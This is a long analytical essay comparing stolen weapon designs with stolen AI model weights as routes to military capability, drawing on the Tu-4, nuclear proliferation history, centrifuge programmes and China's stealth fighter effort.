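# How far possession of weapon designs or AI model weights transfers military capability

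## Designs, weights and what counts as military capability

States have long tried to close military gaps by copying. They study captured weapons and use spies and hackers to steal plans. Much of what they look for is now stored in computer files, such as the drawings of an aircraft, the code of a cyber weapon, or the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. These files are valuable, but how much of the original owner's military strength they transfer is a separate question. The answer matters for government decisions about secrecy, export licences and the protection of AI companies.

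In late 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union kept them, which gave its engineers something better than a blueprint. According to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, they left one aircraft intact as a reference, test-flew another and took the third apart, measuring and photographing about 105,000 parts. Producing a copy, the Tu-4, still took two years and the labour of 900 factories and research institutes. Someone who stole only the drawings would need the same kind of industry to build a working aircraft.

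On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The same day vLLM, an open-source project whose software runs AI models, published a post, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), with a single command that would start the model on eight top-end AI chips. This was possible so quickly partly because the project had already been working on the integration with Moonshot and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, according to vLLM's *A Preview of Production-Scale Kimi K3 Support* (2026). Someone who stole an unpublished model would have to do that work without those companies' help, so same-day use is the best case. But even several months of software work would be a small task compared with the Soviet one.

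### Capability, and the knowledge behind it

Armed forces use the word "capability" for much more than equipment. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Capability Manual* (2022) defines it as the power to achieve a desired operational effect in a given environment, within a given time, and to sustain it for a set period. The manual names nine "fundamental inputs to capability" (FIC) that a force must combine: organisation, command and management, personnel, collective training, major systems, facilities and training areas, supplies, support, and industry. A newer list, in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Lessons in Managing the Australian Army's Capability*, adds data as a tenth. The manual states that "No individual FIC is a capability." Technical data, which would presumably include stolen drawings, is one item in the manual's long description of support.

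That definition barely accounts for the enemy, who matters much more in war. Military capability is therefore better understood as the ability to produce a chosen military effect reliably, at scale and against an opponent who reacts.

Complementary inputs are whatever a holder must add to a design or a model before it works: materials, factories, chips, data, skilled people and organisation. Economists call inputs complementary when each is worth more when the others are present. Espionage seems to follow this pattern, so the same file can be worth a great deal to one thief and almost nothing to another. The defence researchers Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli report in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), written for The Washington Post, that foreign data helps a country most when that country is "almost there", with only one or a few hurdles left.

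Some complementary inputs are knowledge, and not all knowledge can be transferred in files. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes the standard definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which people can therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can; people gain it by practice or from someone who already has it. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who originated the concept, observed that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis, *The Less Apparent Component*, 2013).

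Carrigan's example is Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information about how to build centrifuges, yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and flew to pieces because technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands. A trace of sweat is enough to wreck a rotor spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, and nobody had told the technicians to wear fabric gloves. They worked this out by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably some weeks.

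Even a design's original owner can lose this kind of knowledge. When the United States began refurbishing the warheads of its Trident missiles in the 1990s, it could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank that its own staff had made in the 1980s. Those staff had retired or moved on without leaving adequate records, and making the material again took more than a decade and cost $69 million, according to Gilli and Gilli.

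The border between the two kinds of knowledge also moves. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, so users now need training only on the machine.

### What a weights file contains

Current AI models are large networks of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains a weight as the strength of a connection between two units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting weights are numbers that anyone with access can copy like any other file. The US government similarly defines weights, in NTIA's *Glossary*, as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input.

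Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change or specialise what the model does; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model that developers train further on radiological images. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers part of the stronger model's ability without its weights leaving the owner's possession.

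An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such releases usually leave out the training data and training process, and that a developer cannot take a release back. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and customers use the model by sending requests over the internet.

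Model weights fit poorly into the division between explicit and tacit knowledge. The skill they hold resembles tacit knowledge in its origin, because the model learned it from examples, somewhat as an apprentice does. Nobody wrote it down, and an engineer who reads the weights will not find it set out as instructions. Yet the weights are stored in a file, and a copy performs as well as the original. The DNA-copying machine is a partial parallel, but someone has to manufacture each machine.

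In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and design knowledge that help developers make better models. They note that these insights are scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, whereas weights are a discrete digital object. Weights can reveal some of the insights behind them, but a thief who takes only the weights gets one finished model and little of the ability to develop the next one.

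### From file to effect

There are four stages from possession to military capability: the file, a working copy, a fielded system, and an effect against an opponent who reacts. Something may be missing at each stage.

| Stage | Physical weapon | Cyber weapon | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file | Process details and late changes that never reached the drawings | Companion tools; notes on which software versions the code affects | The model's architecture; training data and methods |
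| A working copy | Materials, machine tools, test sites, practised workers | A target that still has the flaw | Enough suitable chips; software and engineers to run the model |
| A fielded system | Production in quantity, crews, spare parts, bases | Access to the target's network; operators; intelligence about the target | Links to data, sensors or weapons; testing; trained users |
| An effect against an opponent who reacts | Resistance to countermeasures; replacements for losses | New code once the defender repairs the flaw | Changes to the model when an opponent deceives it or alters tactics |

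In Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview for The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli says that stolen designs for physical weapons may lack technical details, be out of date, or leave out how to produce certain materials or fit the parts together. Building from a design is harder still. Soviet agents obtained blueprints of the Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, but an intelligence analyst whom Gilli and Gilli quote judged that Soviet metallurgy "was not up to the job" of reconstructing it. The Soviet atomic bomb, for which spies supplied plans, and China's J-20 fighter raise the same difficulty.

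A cyber weapon, unlike one built from a drawing, can be copied exactly and needs no factory. Its working part is often an exploit, code that uses a flaw in software to make a system do what its owner does not allow. The exploit works only against systems that have the flaw, which the defender can remove. The holder also has to get the code to the target and know what to do once inside, and the file may contain nothing that helps with either.

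An AI model resembles the cyber weapon at the first stage, but at the second it also requires serious hardware. Tse and colleagues say that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute (processing power) and technical expertise, and they expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system, which is useful for understanding the third stage. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Someone with a copy of the weights has the model but must still build the rest of the system. For an army, the rest may include radio links, target data, rules about who may approve a strike, and soldiers who know when to distrust the output.

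The outcome of the last stage depends partly on the opponent. Mauro Gilli stresses in the Gady interview that modern weapons have to withstand enemy countermeasures. A copied weapon that performs well on a test range has not yet met that condition, and neither has a model that does well on a benchmark.

### The cost of one more copy

Copying a file costs almost nothing, whether it holds drawings, an exploit or weights, so cheap copying cannot by itself explain why AI should differ from aircraft. They differ in how much of the finished product the file contains.

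Drawings only describe a product, so someone who steals them avoids part of the design cost but none of the production cost. Soviet engineers could copy their B-29 drawings at will, but Soviet factories still had to build each of the 850 Tu-4s with its own metal, engines and labour. Model weights are the output of training, which is the expensive stage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of inference, or running a model, at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, a thief with GPT-4's weights could have produced more than 15 trillion tokens before the running costs matched the reported training cost.

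The models in this comparison are old, and the calculation assumes the thief can simply rent chips. It also leaves out a change in where ability comes from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the main training run and from extra computing at the time of use. A copy of the weights includes the improvements from those techniques, but the holder has to supply the extra computing. Two holders of identical weights can therefore get different results on a hard problem if one has the computing power to run the model for longer.

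Model weights can be copied for free, but using them costs money, and larger or harder tasks cost more. The same was true of the bomber, except that the holder of the design also had to pay for an industry before the first flight.

### Two starting positions

One school of thought treats a model's weights as the capability. RAND, which gives the most careful version of this view, argues that the weights bring together all the costly ingredients of a model, including compute, data and improvements in method, which anyone without the weights would have to assemble again. To use the model without restriction or monitoring, someone who has the weights needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and it may be possible to infer it from them.

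The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that China could use stolen unreleased models to strengthen its armed forces and cyber operations, and notes that the Chinese military already uses American open models. It adds that Chinese developers could get round American chip controls by distilling a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. If distillation works well, exploiting a stolen model would require less hardware.

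The opposing school sees weights as one input to military capability among many, which is how Australian doctrine treats every input. Gilli and Gilli make the same point about stolen weapons data, writing that military technologies "are not plug-and-play". Their academic article, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), disputes a common assumption in international relations theory that rising states can close a military gap fairly quickly and easily by free riding on the leaders' research. They argue that weapons have grown so complex that an imitator now needs a far more advanced industrial and scientific base than imitators once did. By analogy, a copied model without data, integration and trained users is only one component of a weapon.

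The analogy is weak in one respect, because the Gillis' evidence comes from machines with hundreds of thousands of parts, where a fault in one part can destroy the whole machine, and a weights file has no parts to manufacture. Not every forecast made on this basis has held up, either. In the 2019 interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded. Within a few years, drones were among the main weapons of the war in Ukraine. Many of them were cheap and simple, which fits the Gillis' argument about complexity better than the forecast.

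RAND's argument is also limited, because its two prerequisites concern running and abusing a model, the second stage of the chain. Meeting them does not show that an army could do anything in particular with the result. Much of the disagreement is therefore about different stages, and both sides can be right about their own. They conflict over how far a model's output is from the military effect the holder wants. The output may already be most of a weapon if the aim is to find flaws in an opponent's software, but a holder who wants to sink a ship still needs a missile.

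## Nuclear weapons: why plans alone did not produce bombs

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of how much a copied plan helps in building a weapon. Several states obtained detailed information about a working bomb. Historians know roughly when most of them got it, and a test explosion shows fairly clearly when a state succeeded.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the fullest argument from this record in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They argue that public knowledge makes nuclear weapons impossible to "uninvent", as many people believe, only if the knowledge that matters is explicit. Documents last as long as somebody keeps a copy, but skills that people learn from one another at work decay without practice and can be lost when the last practitioners die. If bomb-making depends on such skills, a state that stopped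 for about two generations would partly have to reinvent the weapon, even with its archive intact. A state that steals the archive today is in a similar position, because it gets the documents without the skills.

MacKenzie and Spinardi investigate whether bomb-making depends on such skills. They draw on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the record of how the bomb spread.

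### From an idea to 3,000 people

Los Alamos was the design centre of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave its first recruits five lectures on what they needed to know. The idea of the bomb was mostly worked out by then, and many physicists thought that little remained to be done except produce the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because he thought putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once the material existed. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had written in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems.

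The first staffing plan was for 43 people, including five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at the laboratory instead of elsewhere. The more general cause, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, was that practical jobs turned out to be harder than they had looked. The staff had expected to buy one component from the armed forces but had to design and test it themselves. In 1944 a new measurement ruled out one of the planned weapons, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. Few of the physicists knew much about the field that the replacement required, and their early work in it was too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience in the field, supplied most of the simple intuitions they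 lacked. By 1945 the laboratory had split into many groups with narrow tasks and no longer resembled a large university physics department.

This history shows that the idea alone was far from enough to build a bomb. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists might have needed only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering, and that historians had not studied the period with the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge in mind.

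### What designers could not write down

By the 1980s weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said these had not replaced their craft. They described the programs as approximations and considered a prediction within 25 percent of the measured explosive energy "pretty good". They relied on judgement to decide which parts of a calculation to trust. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook, but he said he had failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

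New designers acquired judgement by working beside senior colleagues, who also reviewed their proposals, so that judgement belonged partly to the group. Factories also depended on the designers' judgement. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system from plants asking whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

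Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, estimates that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, he writes, the United States had only 50 people at this level. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees put the number of good designers at about 50 in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Both estimates are small for a country that made thousands of warheads.

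The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, since many were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons in which small errors could cause failure. A country's first bomb can be larger and less sensitive to such errors, so the experience of newcomers is better evidence than the testimony of experts.

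### Five recipients

In the first four cases below, somebody received the design of a nuclear weapon or the written knowledge behind it. Two of them involve Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked in the British team at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. The last involves A. Q. Khan, who learned about uranium enrichment at the European company URENCO, used that knowledge in Pakistan's programme, and later sold equipment abroad.

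| Recipient | What it received | What it lacked | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb | Anyone who had worked on that bomb; a nuclear industry | Four years, to a successful test in 1949 |
| Britain | Scientists back from Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and a manual they wrote from memory | Practice in the jobs none of them had done; American test data; enough staff | Five years, from 1947 to a test in 1952 |
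| Livermore | Los Alamos's written knowledge; access to American nuclear material | Design experience; easy contact with Los Alamos staff | Two and a half years from opening to first success, in 1955 |
| Pakistan | Reportedly a tested Chinese design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs | Practice in turning a design into a device | Several years |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts and blueprints, with the promise of a complete production system | People able to use them | No weapon; Libya gave up the programme |

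Fuchs handed over his description in June 1945. Later that year it reached Yuli Khariton, the head of Soviet bomb design, who already had his own design under way but decided that copying the American one would be safer. The copy took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, although Stalin gave it enormous priority. Khariton had to justify his request for 70 people to staff the new design centre, and he ended up needing many times that number. By his account, the Soviet team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The scientists were also amateurs at mass production, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to run it.

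The documents still helped. Together with a history that the American government published in 1945, they gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years. In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), a writer recalls an earlier conversation with Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on that bomb. Flerov said spies had saved one or two years at most, but he was not neutral, since a larger role for the spies would have left less credit for scientists like him. Added to the four years that the work took, these figures imply that the plans shortened the job by between a tenth and a third. Much of the four years went on building reactors and factories, which no bomb design could have replaced.

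Britain had Fuchs and more than twenty other people who had worked in different parts of Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote down what they remembered. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Fuchs was especially useful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and because he had taken papers with him. The group could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they often could not make the parts because none of them had done that particular job.

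In 1944 British planners expected reactors and weapons together to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The team's bomb also differed from the design they started with. They changed the design because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon, and then changed it again.

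Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though it had experienced people and the Soviet Union had only documents. Other British organisations were reluctant to release skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on producing nuclear material. Britain's head start in tacit knowledge therefore mattered less than Stalin's willingness to mobilise a whole economy.

Livermore is the one case in which a shortage of nuclear material cannot explain the delay. The laboratory opened in September 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written. But few of them had designed a weapon, and bad relations between the laboratories made it awkward to get help in person. The first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both fizzled, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released less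 than a tenth of the expected energy.

Dennis treats these failures as an excellent example of how little written knowledge helps a group without experience. The example is less clear than he suggests, because Livermore had deliberately chosen to try something new rather than copy Los Alamos. An archive did not turn novices into successful innovators, but the same novices might have done much better with a proven Los Alamos design, which nobody tested.

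American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb tested in 1966, but that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One of them compared the design to a recipe, which does not guarantee a good cake on the first attempt. Dennis, relying on press reports, dates the transfer to 1982 and adds that it included enough enriched uranium for two bombs, yet did little to speed up Pakistan's program. If that is right, Pakistan had both a working design and the material, and still had to learn how to build a bomb. But the evidence comes from unnamed officials and news stories, and it is much thinner than the evidence for Britain or the Soviet Union.

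Libya was at the other extreme. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* recounts how Khan sold old centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market. Iraq declined his offer because it feared a trap, but Libya and Iran bought. Dennis says that Khan apparently promised Libya a ready-made system for producing weapons, and doubts that anyone there could have operated it. Libya often bought advanced Western arms that its forces could not use, and a complete nuclear factory would have left it dependent on its supplier for every skill. Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to dismantle the programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States before anyone could see how far it might have taken Libya.

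Other programmes that had no design to copy followed the same general pattern. China took about nine years to reach its first test, in 1964. The Soviet Union had promised it a prototype bomb but withheld it, and the Chinese remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". MacKenzie and Spinardi found that, as far as anyone can establish the dates, every later programme took longer than the Manhattan Project.

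Up to 1995, the first nuclear tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have succeeded, even though people usually fail when they first attempt an unfamiliar craft. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their view. The tests may have succeeded partly because these countries spent years on non-nuclear trials before risking material that was so expensive to make.

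### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the US government began testing how far capable beginners could get in designing a nuclear weapon from public information. Managers at Livermore gave the task to two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the aim of this "Nth Country Experiment" was to learn what an unspecified small country might manage. The weapon had to be powerful enough to give such a country "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

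The physicists could use unclassified literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that members' facial expressions would not reveal whether they were on the right track. The managers had allowed one year, but the work took nearly three, partly because it was part-time. The total effort was about three person-years.

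In the hypothetical "test" of April 1967, experts judged a paper design favourably, but nobody built anything. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told the pair that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The report apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from.

This result is evidence against the idea that only someone trained by experienced designers can produce a credible first design. It also suggests that stolen plans save less work than one might think, since three people could do the design work in a few years. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring "knowledge and understanding" was much more difficult.

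The experiment only partly models what a real country would face. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had no factory to run and no suppliers to manage. An appendix to their report assumed that a real programme would need a production complex with several hundred staff, and listed the nuclear material as its largest expense. Fissile material was thus a physical bottleneck, as advanced chips may be for AI. Dobson and Selden were confident in their design, but they did not know it would work until experts with years of testing experience told them. A small country would have had to trust its own calculations or set off a real explosion.

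### Centrifuges and the spread of ordinary skill

If a few good physicists can produce a design, the main obstacle must be making the material. The engineer R. Scott Kemp argues that this obstacle has also shrunk. The usual route to a weapon is now the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s model without foreign help or controlled materials.

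He supports this with the history of about twenty national programmes and with interviews of technical directors. Summaries differ on how many programmes succeeded largely alone. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, the former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes that 13 of 20 built enrichment plants without outside help. Either figure is about two-thirds of the programmes.

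Around 1960, however, American officials estimated that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and a more advanced country's help to build a centrifuge plant, according to documents that the National Security Archive has released. Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools came to exceed what a centrifuge requires.

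Kemp's argument and MacKenzie and Spinardi's concern different steps, so they conflict less than they first seem to. Kemp counted countries that could enrich uranium, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. He also accepts that knowing how to run a research and development programme remains hard. He says that their own political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. His finding does undercut any claim that the necessary skills are rare. A country can develop them at home, as Iran's engineers did when they worked out why their centrifuges were breaking.

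### When skill becomes equipment

Work that depends on tacit knowledge in one generation is often done with standard equipment in the next, as with Kemp's centrifuges and the DNA-copying method PCR. Dennis gives a similar history for the particle accelerator. In the 1930s, a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early type of accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had trained with its inventor at Berkeley, even though the Berkeley group had published many papers on it. Today companies buy accelerators for industrial use.

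MacKenzie and Spinardi use the term "black boxes" for products that a buyer can use without understanding what is inside. Computers are the clearest example. Rooms of people with mechanical calculators did the arithmetic for the first bombs, but by the mid-1990s anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. An AI model that could coach a technician through an unfamiliar task would also reduce the need for skills that no machine has yet replaced.

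Iraq's nuclear weapons programme showed the limits of purchased equipment at the time. It began in the mid-1970s and had money, high priority, plenty of computing power and a relatively large trained workforce. Western companies sold it much of the specialised equipment it wanted, and its staff searched the open literature thoroughly. By the Gulf War of 1991 it still had no bomb and no final design. One assessment based on inspectors' findings called the lack of skilled personnel its "nuclear Achilles heel". That shortage persisted through fifteen years of well-funded buying, but it was only one cause of the failure, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the programme's intended source of plutonium and forced it to take a harder route.

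### How long the delay lasts

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and seldom a "show stopper". A programme without it will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. He cites North Korea as an example of how hard it is to stop a state that has resources, time and a civilian nuclear power programme and has firmly decided to get the bomb. His conclusion fits the cases better than the claim that plans are useless or that they are enough.

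States can also shorten the delay. Successful programmes usually sent their own people abroad to learn, often under the heading of civilian nuclear power, and brought them home to teach others. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, and that the exodus of Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states, which Western governments feared after 1991, did not happen. Dennis, however, reads a 2011 report by international inspectors as evidence that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

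Once a team exists, its next project tends to go faster. By 1995, four countries had followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge matters most for a country's first weapon. A thief with an experienced team is therefore likely to get further than a beginner with the same file.

These facts also weaken the prospect of uninventing nuclear weapons, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit. The Manhattan Project's physicists did not know that a bomb was possible. Everyone now does, and that knowledge alone makes governments more willing to fund an attempt. Nuclear power stations and conventional weapons work preserve some of the relevant skills. A government that wanted only a crude weapon might not need the others, though nobody has shown this in practice. The remaining claim is that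 re-creating an arsenal after a long pause would be slow and visible, perhaps slow enough for other countries to notice and react.

The weapons laboratories take the risk of losing expertise seriously. During a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958, senior American designers left and the younger staff increasingly trusted their computer programs, until a test after the halt showed that the programs had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons. The failure to reproduce Fogbank decades later was a similar loss of expertise. "Nobody majors in nuclear weapons in college," as Gibson (2026) puts it in *Transforming learning*, so Los Alamos now teaches its recruits the craft from the beginning.

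How much the delay helps governments trying to prevent the spread of the bomb depends on how they use it. Even Kemp accepts that export controls can lengthen it by forcing a country to develop technology and solve problems itself. Dennis hopes the extra time will let diplomacy and economic pressure take effect. For both, the final outcome depends on politics, since a government that still wants the bomb after ten years of failures will have trained the people to build one.

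## Fighter aircraft: stolen designs and the industry needed to use them

A country's first atomic bomb can alarm its neighbours even if it is crude. But a fighter aircraft has to beat other fighters, so a copy that performs slightly worse than the original may lose much of its value. China's effort to match American stealth fighters, aided by large-scale hacking, is therefore a demanding test of how much stolen designs help.

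Andrea and Mauro Gilli made it their main case in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They dispute the assumption that latecomers can catch up cheaply by copying, which the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness". In theory, latecomers can also skip the leaders' mistakes and spend the savings on improvements. The Gillis say this happens only under two conditions. The imitator must be able to acquire "absorptive capacity" fairly easily, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled workers and experience it needs to use foreign knowledge. The knowledge must also reach the imitator before the weapon becomes obsolete. They argue that both conditions have become harder to meet as weapons have grown more complex.

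### A bomber that the Soviet Union could copy

The Soviet Union came close enough to meeting both conditions in the 1940s to copy the American B-29 bomber as the Tu-4. Even with complete aircraft to measure, its engineers could not reproduce everything exactly. Because American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, they had to choose the nearest Soviet thickness for each part and recalculate its strength and weight. They replaced the machine guns with Soviet cannon and the engines with a Soviet type, the ASh-73. They could build a suitable engine because Soviet designers had been developing large engines since the 1930s, starting from an American model built under licence.

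The Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, gave the Soviet Union an aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb. It was competitive only briefly, because jet fighters were already entering service when Tu-4 production began in 1947. In 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15s shot down so many B-29s over Korea that American commanders switched the bombers to night raids.

### What complexity changed

According to the Gillis, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. These counts are rough. The B-29, a bomber from the 1940s, had about 105,000 parts, so sources probably define "component" differently. The growth in software is clearer. The F-4 had 1,000 lines of code in 1958, the F-22 had 1.7 million in 2006, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015.

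The more parts a machine has, the more reliable each one must be for all of them to work. Suppose that each part works with probability *p*, regardless of whether the others work. The chance that all *n* parts work is then *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.999, 1,000 parts all work about 37 percent of the time, and 10,000 parts about 0.005 percent of the time. For 300,000 parts to have even a 50 percent chance of all working, no more than about one part in 430,000 could be faulty.

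The calculation shows how a factory accurate enough to build a simple machine can be far too inaccurate to build a complicated one, and stolen drawings do not make the factory more accurate. It does not predict how many aircraft will fly, because real faults are often not independent. One bad batch of metal can spoil many parts at once, which leaves more aircraft without any fault than the formula suggests. Designers also add backup systems, and inspectors catch mistakes.

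It also leaves out parts that are fine individually but do not work together. A thousand parts form about 500,000 pairs, while 300,000 parts form 45 billion. In most pairs, the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. In the Gady interview, Mauro Gilli gives the example of a perfect component that corrodes because of its electrical interaction with the metal next to it.

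Stolen designs may be out of date or lack the details that would prevent such problems, and he adds that some instructions may look wrong to outsiders or be very hard to carry out. The missing details can be very small. Too much chloroform in the water workers use to rinse new welds can cause a catastrophic failure, as can a slight error in the diameter of an engine's cooling holes. On a stealth aircraft, whose shape and coatings reduce the radar signal it reflects, three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch too high are enough to spoil the effect.

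Precision like this has separated weapons factories from civilian ones. During the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce delivered a very reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. By the late Cold War, civilian skills and machines were harder to use for making weapons. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Once it knew which machines it lacked, it bought them in the early 1980s from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

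Know-how is harder to buy because it is spread across so many people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. As with the judgement of bomb designers, much of what they know passes from person to person, and no individual knows enough to take the whole project abroad. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, probably the most admired American aircraft designer of his time, thought the F-117 would never fly. He was right that its shape was aerodynamically very poor, but software kept it in the air by making constant tiny corrections, and that software came out of more than twenty years of other people's work.

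Gilli and Gilli also describe a US Air Force study of restarting F-22 production. The United States stopped building the aircraft in 2011. Six years later, the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost about $10 billion, even though the country owned every drawing and many of the people who had built the aircraft were still working.

### Germany and the Dreadnought, China and the F-22

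The Gillis tested their argument on two rising powers. Imperial Germany tried to match HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906 whose speed and uniform heavy guns made every earlier battleship obsolete. China tried to match the F-22, which entered service in 2005. They chose this pair because China had most of the advantages, so it should have caught up faster if copying had become easier over the century. China's economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88 percent for Germany's between 1890 and 1916, and its military spending rose about tenfold while Germany's doubled. China also had far better access to foreign technology.

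Germany's navy knew of the all-big-gun idea from 1903, yet German yards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, held back research on turbines and resisted bigger ships because their cost might break up the political coalition that funded him. Germany still matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. By 1911 German companies without foreign partners were making turbines that equalled or beat the British ones, and six inches of armour from the Krupp steelworks protected about as well as eight inches of an older British type. The article reports that 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

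Germany caught up quickly but copied little. By the Gillis' own account, the German navy had limited access to British technology and made little use of what it had. Germany succeeded because it could apply the skills of its steel and chemical industries to warships. The case therefore supports their argument about absorptive capacity, but it provides little evidence about the value of stolen plans.

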